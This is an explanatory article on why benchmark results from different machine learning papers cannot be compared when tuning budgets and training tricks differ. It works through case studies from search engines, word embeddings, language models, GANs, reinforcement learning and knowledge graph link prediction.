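# Why benchmark results from different papers cannot be compared when tuning budgets and training tricks differ

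## What a benchmark score depends on

In machine learning, a benchmark is a public dataset with an agreed scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare methods for tasks such as labelling photographs, translating sentences and predicting missing facts. A research group publishes its model's score, later groups list their own scores beside it, and the highest becomes the state of the art. This works only if every method got similar effort, and often the effort was very uneven. A score depends on the method, but also on how many versions of it the researchers tried, which settings they were willing to try, and what extra techniques they used in training. If two papers differ in these other respects, a gap between their scores may have little to do with the methods.

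A benchmark normally has training data, validation data and test data. The training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to fit the training data. Researchers use the validation data to choose between versions of the model, and they hold back the test data for the final score they report.

Researchers must choose some settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts. The best-known is the learning rate, which sets how far the algorithm moves the parameters at each step. Others include the size of the model and the strength of the regulariser, a penalty or procedure added to training to reduce overfitting (fitting quirks of the training data that do not recur in new data). A configuration is one complete choice of values for all the hyperparameters. To tune a method, a researcher runs a series of trials, each of which trains the method under one configuration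 and scores the result on the validation data. The search space is the set of configurations that the search may try, and the tuning budget is the amount of search a method gets, usually counted in trials. In random search, the simplest systematic way to tune, a computer draws configurations at random from the search space. After the last trial, the researcher keeps the configuration with the best validation score and reports how it does on the test data.

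A configuration's score varies somewhat with the seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. The choice of hyperparameters usually matters more. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports 200 trials for each pairing of algorithm and dataset in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from rewards. Scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of the pairings, and in 83% after the researchers removed outlying configurations. Averaging a score over ten seeds therefore usually addresses only the smaller source of variation.

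### How a results table comes together

A baseline is an existing method against which researchers compare a new one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a baseline as an experimental control, and a strong baseline as one tuned with at least as much care and computing power as the new method. The guidelines in *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), written for people who study algorithms that tune or select other algorithms, also call for giving the baseline the same treatment as the method under study.

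Few benchmark tables compare methods that were tuned equally. Researchers tune their own method for as many trials as their compute allows. Tuning every competing method as thoroughly takes far more work than running its public code at default settings, and copying a score from its paper takes even less. The table may then contain scores from half a dozen papers, each obtained with a different and often unstated number of tuning trials.

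*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020. Papers rarely copied scores from earlier work before 2015, but nearly 40% of those from 2019 and 2020 compared new systems with copied scores. Copied scores can mislead even when tuning is not a factor. Marie and colleagues scored one system's Japanese-to-English output several times with BLEU, the field's usual measure of overlap with a human translation, and changed only how they split and cleaned the text. This moved the score from 25.5 to 27.8.

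A more recent count covers graph learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with networks of linked items. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used a language model to extract the results from 885 papers. In 67.1% of them, at least one method had a score significantly worse than one already on record for the same method in another paper. The lower score was either copied from older work or came from a new run that performed worse. In 38.5% of cases, the better score would have closed at least half the distance to the best known result on that dataset. The 67.1% figure is probably too high, because Ritzert's software can mix results from incompatible set-ups and counts any difference as significant when neither paper gives a measure of spread. It also counts a whole paper when only one of its results falls short. Among individual results, the share with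 a better score elsewhere was highest on a dataset called Actor, at 29.6%.

Copying published results saves the time and cost of reproducing other people's systems, as Marie and colleagues note, and sometimes there is no code to run. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, checked the papers that five leading conferences accepted between 2021 and 2025, and found that the proportion with public code fell at all five in 2025. At two of them the decline had begun in 2023. In their experience, authors say that they lack time to tidy the code, that the person who wrote it has left, or that a company wants to keep it private. Even when the code is available, it may need hardware that few groups own, or may not do what the paper describes. Reimplementing a method from its paper can also fail. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite Edward Raff's attempt to rebuild 255 papers without the original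 code, which succeeded for 63.5% of them.

Incentives can also affect benchmark scores, even when researchers act in good faith. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2018) observes that reviewers seem not to demand sound statistics and may favour high scores, so a group with spare computing time has reason to use it to tune its own model. Tuning a baseline can only narrow the gap that the group hopes to publish. The review *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) draws on several studies to describe the resulting pattern, in which researchers fine-tune the algorithm they favour and often leave the baselines without proper tuning.

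### Papers with Code

Public leaderboards collected these numbers in one place. The largest, Papers with Code, started in 2018 as a community site that linked papers to their code and reported results. It joined Facebook AI in December 2019, according to the company's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates*. At about that time it had more than 18,000 papers, 1,500 leaderboards and 1,000 tasks, according to Coursera, which cites one of the site's creators. Authors and third parties could submit results, and newcomers to a task could immediately see which methods had scored highest.

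A leaderboard helps with outdated baselines, because anyone can look up whether a baseline has a better score on record. Ritzert found fewer outdated baselines on the datasets of the Open Graph Benchmark, whose maintainers keep a leaderboard by hand. But a leaderboard that collects reported scores still ranks results from different papers, obtained with different amounts of search. It can replace an old score with a newer one and still rank a method that had 5 trials below a method that had 100.

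Papers with Code shut down in July 2025. López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, consider part of the loss permanent, including historical results tables and links that third parties had contributed. Much of the rest survives in the *paperswithcode Archive* on Hugging Face, a platform where many researchers publish models and data. The archive has about 576,000 paper records, 300,000 links between papers and code, and evaluation tables. Hugging Face said it would continue the project, but López-Moreno and colleagues point out that the company accepts only results from models that are public on its platform and run in its supported evaluation software. These requirements make a score easier to check, but readers still can't tell from them how much tuning went into the model. In May 2026 a member of Hugging Face's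 open-source team launched a revival under the old name, and a week later Niels (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, reported that it had about 3,000 evaluations.

### Five trials against a hundred

A small calculation shows how much the size of the search can matter. Suppose two groups work on the same benchmark, scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better. Group A has one method and group B another, and the two methods are equally good. For either method, the validation score of a randomly drawn configuration follows a normal distribution with mean 30 and standard deviation 2. Group A runs 5 trials, group B runs 100, and each group reports its best score.

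Let F(x) be the probability that one trial scores x or less. If the trials are independent, the probability that all n of them score x or less is F(x) multiplied by itself n times, or F(x)ⁿ. That is the probability that the best of them scores x or less. With f(x) for the density of a single trial's score, the expected best is

E(best of n) = ∫ x · n · f(x) · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

For a normal distribution, this reduces to the mean plus the standard deviation times a constant that depends only on n. Bajgar and colleagues, who set out this derivation, give the constant as 1.163 for 5 trials. For 100 trials it is about 2.508. Group A should expect to report 30 + 2 × 1.163, or about 32.3, and group B 30 + 2 × 2.508, or about 35.0. The two papers would show a gap of 2.7 points between identical methods.

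If group A's method were one point better, so that its trials averaged 31, its expected best of 5 would rise to 33.3, still below 35.0.

| Trials | Constant | Expected best, mean 30 | Expected best, mean 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30.0 | 31.0 |
| 5 | 1.163 | 32.3 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 33.1 | 34.1 |
| 28 | 2.014 | 34.0 | 35.0 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 35.0 | 36.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.241 | 36.5 | 37.5 |

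Group A would need about 28 trials to match, on average, a worse method that had 100. It could win a particular comparison by luck, but with 5 trials its better method scores higher only about one time in seven.

The groups would normally publish test scores, which correlate imperfectly with validation scores. Bajgar and colleagues account for this by multiplying the gain from extra trials by the correlation between the two. If test scores have the same mean and spread as validation scores and the correlation is 0.5, the spurious gap between equal methods halves to about 1.3 points, which is still enough to hide a true advantage of one point.

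For *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition*, Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues (2019) trained 25,000 image classifiers from a single search space, in which the networks varied in depth and width. From this pool they repeatedly drew one set of 100 networks and another of 1,000, and compared the lowest error in each. Over 5,000 repetitions, the larger set had the lower error 90% of the time. Chance alone predicts about this result, because each of 1,100 independent draws is equally likely to be the best, so the best falls in the larger set with probability 1,000/1,100, or 91%. When they compared the full spread of errors in two such sets instead of the single best network, a standard statistical test showed no evidence of a difference.

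The counting argument holds for any continuous distribution of scores, but the 2.7-point figure assumes a normal distribution, which has no upper limit. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and extra trials help less and less as scores approach a ceiling. Real scores can also be lopsided. Radosavovic and colleagues found a small group of very good networks and a long tail of bad ones. For scores like these, a normal distribution with the same mean and spread would exaggerate the benefit of going from 5 trials to 100. *Show Your Work* (Card, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) avoids assuming a normal distribution by estimating the expected best score from a method's own trials.

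The formula also assumes that trials are independent. This holds for random search, but not for hand tuning, where a researcher chooses each configuration based on previous results, or for Bayesian optimisation, where software picks the next configuration using a statistical model of the scores so far. Hand tuning is common. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* cites a survey of two leading conferences, NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020, in which manual tuning accounted for around 45%. Even the number of trials is unclear with hand tuning, because a researcher who has used similar models for years starts with a good idea of where to look.

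### Three causes of a misleading gap

Unequal budgets are the cause in the example above, and budgets can remain unequal even when researchers try to equalise them. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) gave three AutoML systems, which choose and tune models automatically, the same nominal time limit. Two stopped when the time was up, but the paper's own system used the limit only as a check on its main loop, so the same setting did not guarantee the same running time. The paper recommends reporting the time each system actually used.

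Unequal search spaces can distort a comparison even when the trial counts match, because 100 trials in a range full of good settings are more useful than 100 in a range that mostly misses them. Radosavovic and colleagues sampled ResNeXt networks from two search spaces that differed only in the values they allowed; one permitted layers up to 256 channels wide and the other up to 1,024. The space with wider layers yielded a larger share of good networks at every error level, and most of the difference came from network size. Choosing a search space can also take trials. In one experiment, *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) used 24 trials per optimizer (the algorithm that updates a model's parameters) in an initial space to choose a final one, then 16 in the final space. A table that listed only the last 16 would understate the search by more than half.

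The remaining cause is a training trick that only one model gets. A training trick is a change to the training procedure that could also work for other models, such as a new regulariser, a new loss function (the quantity minimised during training) or a new form of negative sampling, which trains a model to score true examples above a sample of presumably false ones. Authors often introduce a new model and a new trick in the same paper. If they copy the baseline's score from an older paper, the baseline was trained without the trick, and the gap between the scores mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the trick. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a similar habit at the testing stage in image segmentation, where some authors raise a benchmark score by combining several predictions for each image and barely mention it in the paper. More tuning trials for the baseline will not remove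 the gap caused by a training trick if the trick lies outside the baseline's search space, so researchers have to retrain the old model with the new trick.

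## Tuned old methods catch up with new ones, 2009 to 2018

Between 2009 and 2018, researchers in several fields tuned older methods carefully or gave them newer training tricks, then compared them again with their successors. The older methods often closed much of the gap and sometimes outperformed the newer ones. The first warning came from search-engine research and was based mostly on a review of published papers.

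### A decade of search-engine papers

Information retrieval, the study of search engines, has long had shared benchmarks. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which runs evaluations of search systems, releases test collections of documents, queries and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. Research groups enter their systems in the year a collection comes out, and later authors reuse the collection to test new techniques. The usual score is mean average precision (MAP), which runs from 0 to 1. For each relevant document a system returns, precision is the share of results that are relevant from the top of the ranked list down to that document. A query's average precision is the mean of these values over all its relevant documents, with zero for any the system missed, and MAP is the mean over all queries.

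Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, asked whether ten years of new techniques had improved search. They went through papers from the SIGIR (1998 to 2008) and CIKM (2004 to 2008) conferences. For each relevant paper, they recorded the scores of the baseline and the supposedly improved system. A workshop paper on the same survey, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, 2009), reports 108 relevant papers.

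Dozens of papers reported gains, many of them statistically significant, but scores on the standard search task showed no upward trend over the decade. Many baselines fell below the median of the original TREC entries, and only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic entry. On the TREC 7 collection, the public search engine Terrier had a MAP of 0.248, better than all but four of the results that had appeared since its release in 2005. A group could raise a baseline from, say, 0.18 to 0.20, report a significant improvement, and still score well below free software.

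Readers also had a hard time spotting the stagnation by comparing papers. The 108 papers used 83 different test collections, made by splitting or merging 11 basic ones, and scores on different variants are not comparable. The one clear exception to the stagnation was a 2003 TREC task of finding key web pages on a topic, where scores kept rising.

Armstrong and colleagues questioned the value of even a significant gain over a weak baseline, because the new technique might add nothing to a strong system. Adding related words to a query, for example, may help a crude system but do little for one that already handles synonyms well. In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) describe how Armstrong's group tested this in 2009 by switching common techniques on and off in a single search engine. The gains added up on average, but the benefit of one technique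 depended on which others were already on. Kharazmi's group then tried newer techniques on a wider range of systems, including 71 TREC entries from 2009 to 2011. A significant gain over a weak baseline was a poor predictor of a gain over a strong one, and some techniques made strong baselines worse.

They also thought that readers had drawn too bleak a conclusion from the 2009 charts. Those charts mixed experiments that used only a query's short title with experiments that used its full description, and the best TREC score marked on them usually came from a system that used the longer text. Among the short-query experiments, later papers beat the best short-query TREC score more than once on every collection, and on two collections most of them did. The best TREC entry is also a demanding target because, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, the winner of a large field probably owes something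 to luck. There is therefore strong evidence that baselines were weak, but weaker evidence that a decade passed without progress.

### Word vectors

A survey can show that baselines were weak, but measuring how much tuning matters requires tuning the old methods and running them again. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan did this in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (2015). Word embeddings represent each word as a vector (a list of numbers) so that words with similar meanings have similar vectors.

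The older, count-based approach starts with a large table that has a row for each word and a column for each context, meaning a word that occurs within a few positions of it in running text. Each cell measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. The standard measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) · P(c)) ]

Here P(w, c) is the share of all word-context pairs that consist of word w and context c, P(w) is the share that contain w, and P(c) is the share that contain c. Researchers usually replace negative values with zero, which gives positive PMI (PPMI). They may then compress the table to a few hundred columns with singular value decomposition (SVD).

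The neural approach became popular in 2013 with word2vec, a program by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues. Its main training method, skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), adjusts the vectors to separate true word-context pairs from random ones. In 2014 Marco Baroni and colleagues compared neural and count-based methods and found the neural ones clearly ahead on many tests. Levy and colleagues attributed much of this lead to the settings. Word2vec ran with the settings its designers recommended, which they had already tuned to some extent, while the count-based methods ran with plain ones.

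Most of these settings could work for count-based methods too. From word2vec, Levy and colleagues took a context window that gives nearby words more weight, random removal of very frequent words, smoothing of the context counts, and a shift in the PMI values that corresponds to the number of negative samples. From GloVe, a rival neural method, they took the idea of adding a word's context vector to its word vector. They also changed how SVD weights its columns, because word2vec treats words and contexts more symmetrically than traditional SVD does.

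The smoothing addresses a known flaw in PMI. A rare context has a tiny P(c), and since P(c) is in the denominator, one chance meeting with a rare context can produce a higher value than many meetings with a common one. When word2vec draws random contexts as negative examples, it first raises each context's count to the power 0.75, which makes rare contexts a little more likely. Levy and colleagues put the same adjusted probability into the PMI formula in place of P(c), where #(c) is the number of pairs that contain c:

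P₀.₇₅(c) = #(c)^0.75 / (sum of #(c′)^0.75 over all contexts c′)

Suppose a toy text has 10,000 word-context pairs. Ten common contexts appear in 900 pairs each, and 100 rare contexts appear in 10 pairs each. One word appears in 100 pairs, 27 of them with one common context and one with a rare context. With natural logarithms, plain PMI is 1.10 for the common context and 2.30 for the rare one, so the rare context scores higher even though it appeared with the word only once. Smoothing lowers the common context's probability from 0.090 to 0.075 and raises the rare one's from 0.0010 to 0.0025. The PMI values become nearly equal, at 1.29 for the common context and 1.37 for the rare one.

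The shift comes from the number of negative examples, k, that word2vec draws for each true pair. Levy and Goldberg had shown earlier that SGNS reaches its optimum when the product of a word's vector and a context's vector equals PMI(w, c) − log k. A count-based method can copy this by subtracting log k from every cell and then replacing negative values with zero. With k = 5, this subtracts 1.61. In the toy text, before smoothing, the rare context's 2.30 becomes 0.69 and the common context's 1.10 becomes 0, so only strong associations remain above zero. The copy is incomplete because a larger k also gives SGNS more data for learning what a false pair looks like.

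Smoothing had almost no downside. It raised PPMI's scores by about three points per test on average, and from 44.3% to 53.5% on a set of analogy questions from Microsoft Research (MSR). Using more than one negative sample improved SGNS on all eight tests, but the corresponding shift made SVD worse on all eight, by as much as 14.9 points. Because a trick that helps one method can badly hurt another, a fair search space has to include the option of leaving it out.

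For the full comparison, Levy and colleagues built 672 sets of word vectors from 1.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. Six tests compare the vectors with human ratings of word similarity, and two use analogy questions, such as "good is to best as smart is to what?". They chose the settings on half of each test set, scored the vectors on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The table shows five of the tests, with a context window of two words on each side and scores multiplied by 100. The first two columns of scores roughly recreate the uneven comparison, and the other three show each method after tuning.

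| Test | PPMI, plain settings | SGNS, word2vec settings | PPMI, tuned | SVD, tuned | SGNS, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim relatedness | 54.0 | 62.3 | 69.9 | 67.1 | 67.5 |
| MEN similarity | 68.8 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 77.7 | 77.3 |
| SimLex similarity | 33.8 | 42.3 | 38.2 | 42.5 | 43.3 |
| Google analogies | 65.0 | 62.5 | 67.7 | 59.1 | 68.9 |
| MSR analogies | 43.9 | 54.6 | 53.5 | 46.8 | 64.4 |

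On WordSim relatedness, SGNS led PPMI by 8.3 points before tuning and trailed it by 2.4 after. Over all six similarity tests, tuned SVD averaged 63.3 and tuned SGNS 63.0. Levy and colleagues concluded that neither family of methods had a consistent advantage, and warned that other tasks or data might give other answers. The MSR analogies, which test grammar, were an exception. Tuning raised both PPMI and SGNS by almost ten points there, so SGNS stayed nearly 11 points ahead.

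### Language models

Levy and colleagues chose from a fixed grid of settings. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind and Oxford ran a much larger, automatic search on neural language models, which assign a probability to each possible next word in a text. These models are usually scored by perplexity, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 60 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words.

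Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared three designs. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), from 1997, was the standard baseline. The recurrent highway network (RHN), from 2016, had set records on several datasets. An automated search had picked the third, NAS, from thousands of candidates. The researchers gave each design the same number of parameters, usually 10 or 24 million, so that size would not decide the result.

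They tuned each model with Google Vizier, a Bayesian optimisation tool. The search covered six hyperparameters: the learning rate, the strength of a regulariser called weight decay, the share of the parameters that went into word vectors, and three rates of dropout, a regulariser that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Deep LSTMs had a fourth dropout rate. One four-layer LSTM took about 1,500 trials. A grid with five values for each of six hyperparameters would have needed 5⁶, or 15,625, trials to get near the same result. The paper's figure of nearly 8,000 comes from computing 6⁵ by mistake.

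The table below gives test scores for the largest version of each model in the new runs, alongside published Penn Treebank scores for models of about the same size. Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2 are text collections for word-level models. Enwik8 tests character-level prediction and is scored in bits per character, where lower is again better.

| Design | Penn Treebank, published | Penn Treebank, re-run | Wikitext-2, re-run | Enwik8, re-run |
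|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 | 58.3 | 65.9 | 1.30 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 | 1.30 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 | 1.33 |

In the published scores, the LSTM was 13 perplexity points worse than the RHN. After the new search it was about 4 points better, and almost 10 points better on Wikitext-2. Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with different seeds and concluded that a gap of 1.0 was reliable in this set-up. On Enwik8 the re-run LSTM and RHN tied, but both did worse than the best published RHN, which scored 1.27 and had been trained for about ten times as long.

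Not all of the LSTM's 20-point improvement came from the search. The earlier score of 78.4 dates from 2014, before two techniques that Melis and colleagues used became common. These were using the same vectors for reading words and for predicting them, and applying dropout to the network's memory from one word to the next. Their best LSTM had a perplexity of 63.2 without the shared vectors and 64.5 without the memory dropout. The Wikitext-2 results are a cleaner measure of tuning alone. A one-layer LSTM with settings from Penn Treebank scored 76.3 on Wikitext-2, and the same design tuned on Wikitext-2 scored 65.9. According to Melis and colleagues, earlier Wikitext-2 results had also used settings from Penn Treebank.

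The RHN improved much less than the LSTM in the new search. Melis and colleagues thought this was most likely because the RHN's creators had already tuned it more thoroughly. They called such tuning "nearly unavoidable during model development", but could not rule out that their own set-up favoured LSTMs. Unequal search is only one obstacle to checking language-model results. As late as 2023, Herel and Mikolov wrote in *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling* that published results were often very difficult, and sometimes impossible, to reproduce in full.

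### Image generators

In the same year, a team at Google Brain measured how the ranking of several types of generative adversarial network (GAN) changed as the tuning budget grew. A GAN is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. By 2017 there were many variants, most of which differed mainly in their loss functions.

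Scoring generated images is hard because there is no correct answer to check against. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, researchers pass real and generated images through a classifier that someone has already trained, record the activity of one of its layers, and compare the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of the two sets of records:

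FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

A lower FID means the generated images are statistically closer to the real ones. The team checked that the score was stable and that it got worse when a generator left out whole categories of image. FID can't detect copying, though, so a model that memorised its training images would score perfectly.

They compared seven GANs and an older kind of image generator, the variational autoencoder, all with essentially the same network architecture. They ran each model with 100 random configurations on each of four image datasets. To estimate what a smaller search would have found, they drew 5,000 subsets of the 100 runs for each budget and recorded the best FID in each subset. The experiments took the equivalent of about 6.85 years on a single graphics processor.

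Lucic and colleagues found that no GAN was consistently best, and that a "bad" model with a large budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget. At small budgets, they found no statistically significant differences between the models. They concluded that most models could reach similar scores given enough tuning and restarts, and that no variant consistently beat the non-saturating GAN (NS GAN) from the original 2014 paper. They recommended reporting the range of best scores a method reaches at a fixed budget, rather than a single best score.

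Their own results support the conclusion about similar scores only in part. After the search they took each model's best configuration, trained it 50 times with different seeds, and reported the average FID without outliers. These are the figures for the GANs:

| Dataset | Best GAN | NS GAN (2014) | Worst GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6.7 (WGAN) | 6.8 | 20.3 (WGAN-GP) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 21.5 (WGAN) | 26.5 | 30.7 (LSGAN) |
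| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 55.2 (WGAN) | 58.5 | 87.1 (LSGAN) |
| CelebA (faces) | 30.0 (WGAN-GP) | 55.0 | 65.6 (MM GAN) |

The differences on CelebA are large. WGAN-GP's average of 30.0 is little more than half the original GAN's, and the standard deviations across seeds are only about 1 and 3. Yet WGAN-GP was the worst of the seven models on MNIST. WGAN, a 2017 variant, beat the 2014 original on all four datasets, though by only 0.1 on MNIST, and its lead depended on a wide search. When the team narrowed the search ranges using results from Fashion-MNIST and allowed 50 trials per model, the 2014 GAN's good ranges carried over to other datasets, while WGAN was more sensitive to the choice of ranges. The older model might therefore be a sensible choice for someone with little time to tune, but perhaps not for someone with a lot of computing power and a dataset of faces.

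### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, two implementations of the same method can also behave very differently. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) studied four popular algorithms on simulated robots that learn to move, mainly a one-legged hopper and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. The score is the total reward the robot collects, so higher is better. They varied one setting at a time, keeping the others at their defaults, and ran each choice with five random seeds.

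Small choices had large effects. With two hidden layers of 64 units in the network that picks the robot's actions, an algorithm called PPO averaged 2,790 on the hopper and 2,201 on HalfCheetah. With layers of 400 and 300 units, also a common choice in the literature, it averaged 61 and −1,180. This drop doesn't show that large networks are bad for PPO, because Henderson and colleagues didn't retune the learning rate or the limit on each update, and they note that a larger network may need a different rate or a tighter limit. Rescaling the rewards, a routine step with the algorithm DDPG, stopped DDPG from learning in some cases.

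They also ran three public implementations of TRPO, an algorithm from 2015, with the same network and hyperparameters. On HalfCheetah, the original code averaged 1,939 points, the version in the rllab library averaged 834, and the version in OpenAI's Baselines library averaged 205. On the hopper, the OpenAI version was the best of the three. A paper comparing PPO, a later algorithm, with TRPO on HalfCheetah would report a lead of about 2,000 points if it used the OpenAI version of TRPO. If it used the original code, the lead would be 262 points, which is less than PPO's own standard error of 323.

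Henderson et al. (2018) ran TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with identical settings and different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups differed significantly (p = 0.0016). This shows that a comparison based on five seeds can find a difference where the algorithm and settings are the same, though one split of ten runs isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

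Henderson and colleagues recommended tuning a baseline until it at least matches the score its creators reported, checking any new implementation against the original code, and publishing all hyperparameters for the baselines as well as the new method. Their results show how easily an author can understate a baseline's performance. They did not compare fully tuned older algorithms with newer ones, so their results leave open which algorithm is best.

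### Were the newer methods no better?

These studies give good reason to distrust many published gaps. Showing that the newer methods had no advantage would require tuning both sides, because a newer method might also improve with more search. Armstrong and colleagues tuned neither side of the comparisons they surveyed. Levy, Melis and Lucic, each with colleagues, tuned both old and new methods, so their results are better evidence about the methods themselves.

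More search helps new methods, but it usually helps neglected ones more. In the earlier example of two equal methods, going from 5 trials to 100 added 2.7 points, but going on to 1,000 adds only 1.5. If an author has already run hundreds of trials on a new model, another search will probably find little more. The language-model results fit this pattern. Compared with the published scores on Penn Treebank, the LSTM improved by 20 points, with some help from newer techniques, while the RHN improved by 3 and NAS by 4. Old baselines among knowledge-graph models, which predict missing facts in a database, also improved greatly with retraining. Still, a method that really is better can keep its lead after any amount of tuning, as SGNS did on the MSR analogies.

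Even the studies that tuned both old and new methods did not search them equally. Levy and colleagues tried 432 versions of SVD, 144 of SGNS, 72 of PPMI and 24 of GloVe, because more of the transferable settings applied to some methods than to others. SGNS beat GloVe on every task, but it had six times as many attempts. They argue that GloVe didn't need the extra settings because it already learns some of what the smoothing and the shift do for the other methods, but the experiment doesn't test this. Melis and colleagues tried LSTMs with one, two and four layers on the two word-level datasets, but only one-layer NAS models and five-layer RHNs. With one layer each and 24 million parameters, the LSTM and NAS were practically tied on Penn Treebank, at 59.5 and 59.7. NAS did worse than the LSTM on Wikitext-2. An automated search had chosen the NAS design for its Penn Treebank scores, so this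 may mean that the design fitted Penn Treebank too closely. Melis and colleagues say they would need results for deeper NAS models to be sure.

Giving every method the same number of trials may not be fair either. A method with more hyperparameters has a larger space to search, so 100 random trials cover it less thoroughly. Lucic and colleagues accept this handicap because anyone who uses the method in practice faces it too. That is reasonable if the aim is to advise someone with a limited tuning budget. If the aim is to find out which method is better when each is tuned well, 100 trials may be too few, and a method that looks mediocre may just be hard to tune.

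A fixed architecture can also hide real differences. Lucic and colleagues warned that larger networks and higher-resolution images might separate the GANs more clearly, and that they couldn't rule out some models doing much better under conditions they had not explored. In *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2018), members of the same team examined other parts of GAN training and noted that GANs take a lot of tuning and a "non-trivial amount of 'tricks'" to train. Later comparisons found differences between models. In the large benchmark released with *StudioGAN* (2022), a library that can reproduce 30 GANs from shared components, StyleGAN2 tended to produce more varied but lower-quality images than BigGAN, and was harder to train when the image categories differed greatly.

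Research on search engines shows how a comparison can mislead when the baseline is poorly tuned. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, Lin (2018) took two recent papers on neural ranking and tuned a much older method on Robust04, the TREC collection both had used. The method combined BM25, which scores documents against a query, with RM3, which expands the query using words from the top results. In one paper, the best neural model had a mean average precision (MAP) of 0.2971, against 0.2865 for its own RM3 baseline. Lin's tuned version scored 0.2973. The other paper had used neural models to raise a BM25 baseline from 0.238 to 0.272, and Lin's version scored 0.299. Implementations of BM25 differ in many small ways, but Lin thought the biggest difference was tuning effort.

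Lin had tuned only the old method, and the neural models could still have improved with more tuning or a stronger starting point. Neural rankers usually reorder a list of results that a simpler method has found, so they might also improve on the results of a well-tuned BM25 and RM3. Yang, Lu and colleagues, including Lin, tested this with five neural models in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019), and one improved significantly on the strong baseline. They also found no upward trend in published scores on Robust04. In *The neural hype, justified!*, published in the December 2019 issue of *SIGIR Forum*, Lin recanted the criticism and pointed to a year of rapid progress. Much of the work Lin cites there uses BERT, a language model that learns from large amounts of ordinary text before being trained to rank documents. The tuned baseline was a fair test of the models of 2018, but it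 could not show how well the next year's models would do.

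## Knowledge graph embeddings: how each new model came with new training methods, 2011 to 2019

Old search engines and language models fell behind in published tables mainly because researchers had tuned them too little. Knowledge graph research had a further problem because training methods changed along with the models. Between 2011 and 2019 researchers published a series of models for predicting missing facts, most of them with a new loss function, regulariser or way of choosing false examples. Papers then compared these models with older ones whose scores dated from before those training tricks.

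A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Einstein, bornIn, Ulm). Most of the benchmarks came from Freebase, a public collection of general facts, and WordNet, a database of links between words. Knowledge graphs are never complete, and link prediction is the task of finding the missing triples. The models described here represent each entity (a person, place or thing) and each relation as a vector, called an embedding. A scoring function turns the three vectors of a triple into one number, and a higher number means a more plausible fact.

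### Ranking the missing entity

Researchers test these models on true triples held out of the training data. Each test triple yields two questions, such as (Einstein, bornIn, ?) and (?, bornIn, Ulm). The model scores every entity in the graph as a possible answer, and the researchers record the rank of the correct one.

A question can have several correct answers, and a model should not lose marks for ranking another true answer first. Bordes, Usunier and colleagues (2013), in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, therefore proposed filtered ranking, which became the standard. Before computing the rank, researchers delete every other answer that forms a triple in the training, validation or test data. Suppose a model gives these scores for (?, bornIn, Ulm), and the training data already records that the actress Hildegard Knef was born there:

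| Candidate | Score | Raw rank | Filtered rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hildegard Knef | 4.1 | 1 | deleted |
| Max Planck | 3.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Albert Einstein | 2.9 | 3 | 2 |
| Marie Curie | 1.0 | 4 | 3 |

Einstein's filtered rank is 2. For the other question, (Einstein, bornIn, ?), suppose the model puts Munich, Zurich and Berlin above Ulm, so the correct answer has rank 4. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages 1 divided by the rank over both questions for all N test triples:

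MRR = (1 / 2N) · Σ (1 / rank of correct subject + 1 / rank of correct object)

With this single test triple, MRR is (1/2 + 1/4) / 2 = 0.375, or 37.5%. Without the filter it would be 29.2%. MRR depends mostly on the top of the list, because moving an answer from second place to first adds 0.5 to that question's value, while moving it from 100th to 50th adds only 0.01. Papers often also report Hits@10, the share of questions with the correct answer in the top ten.

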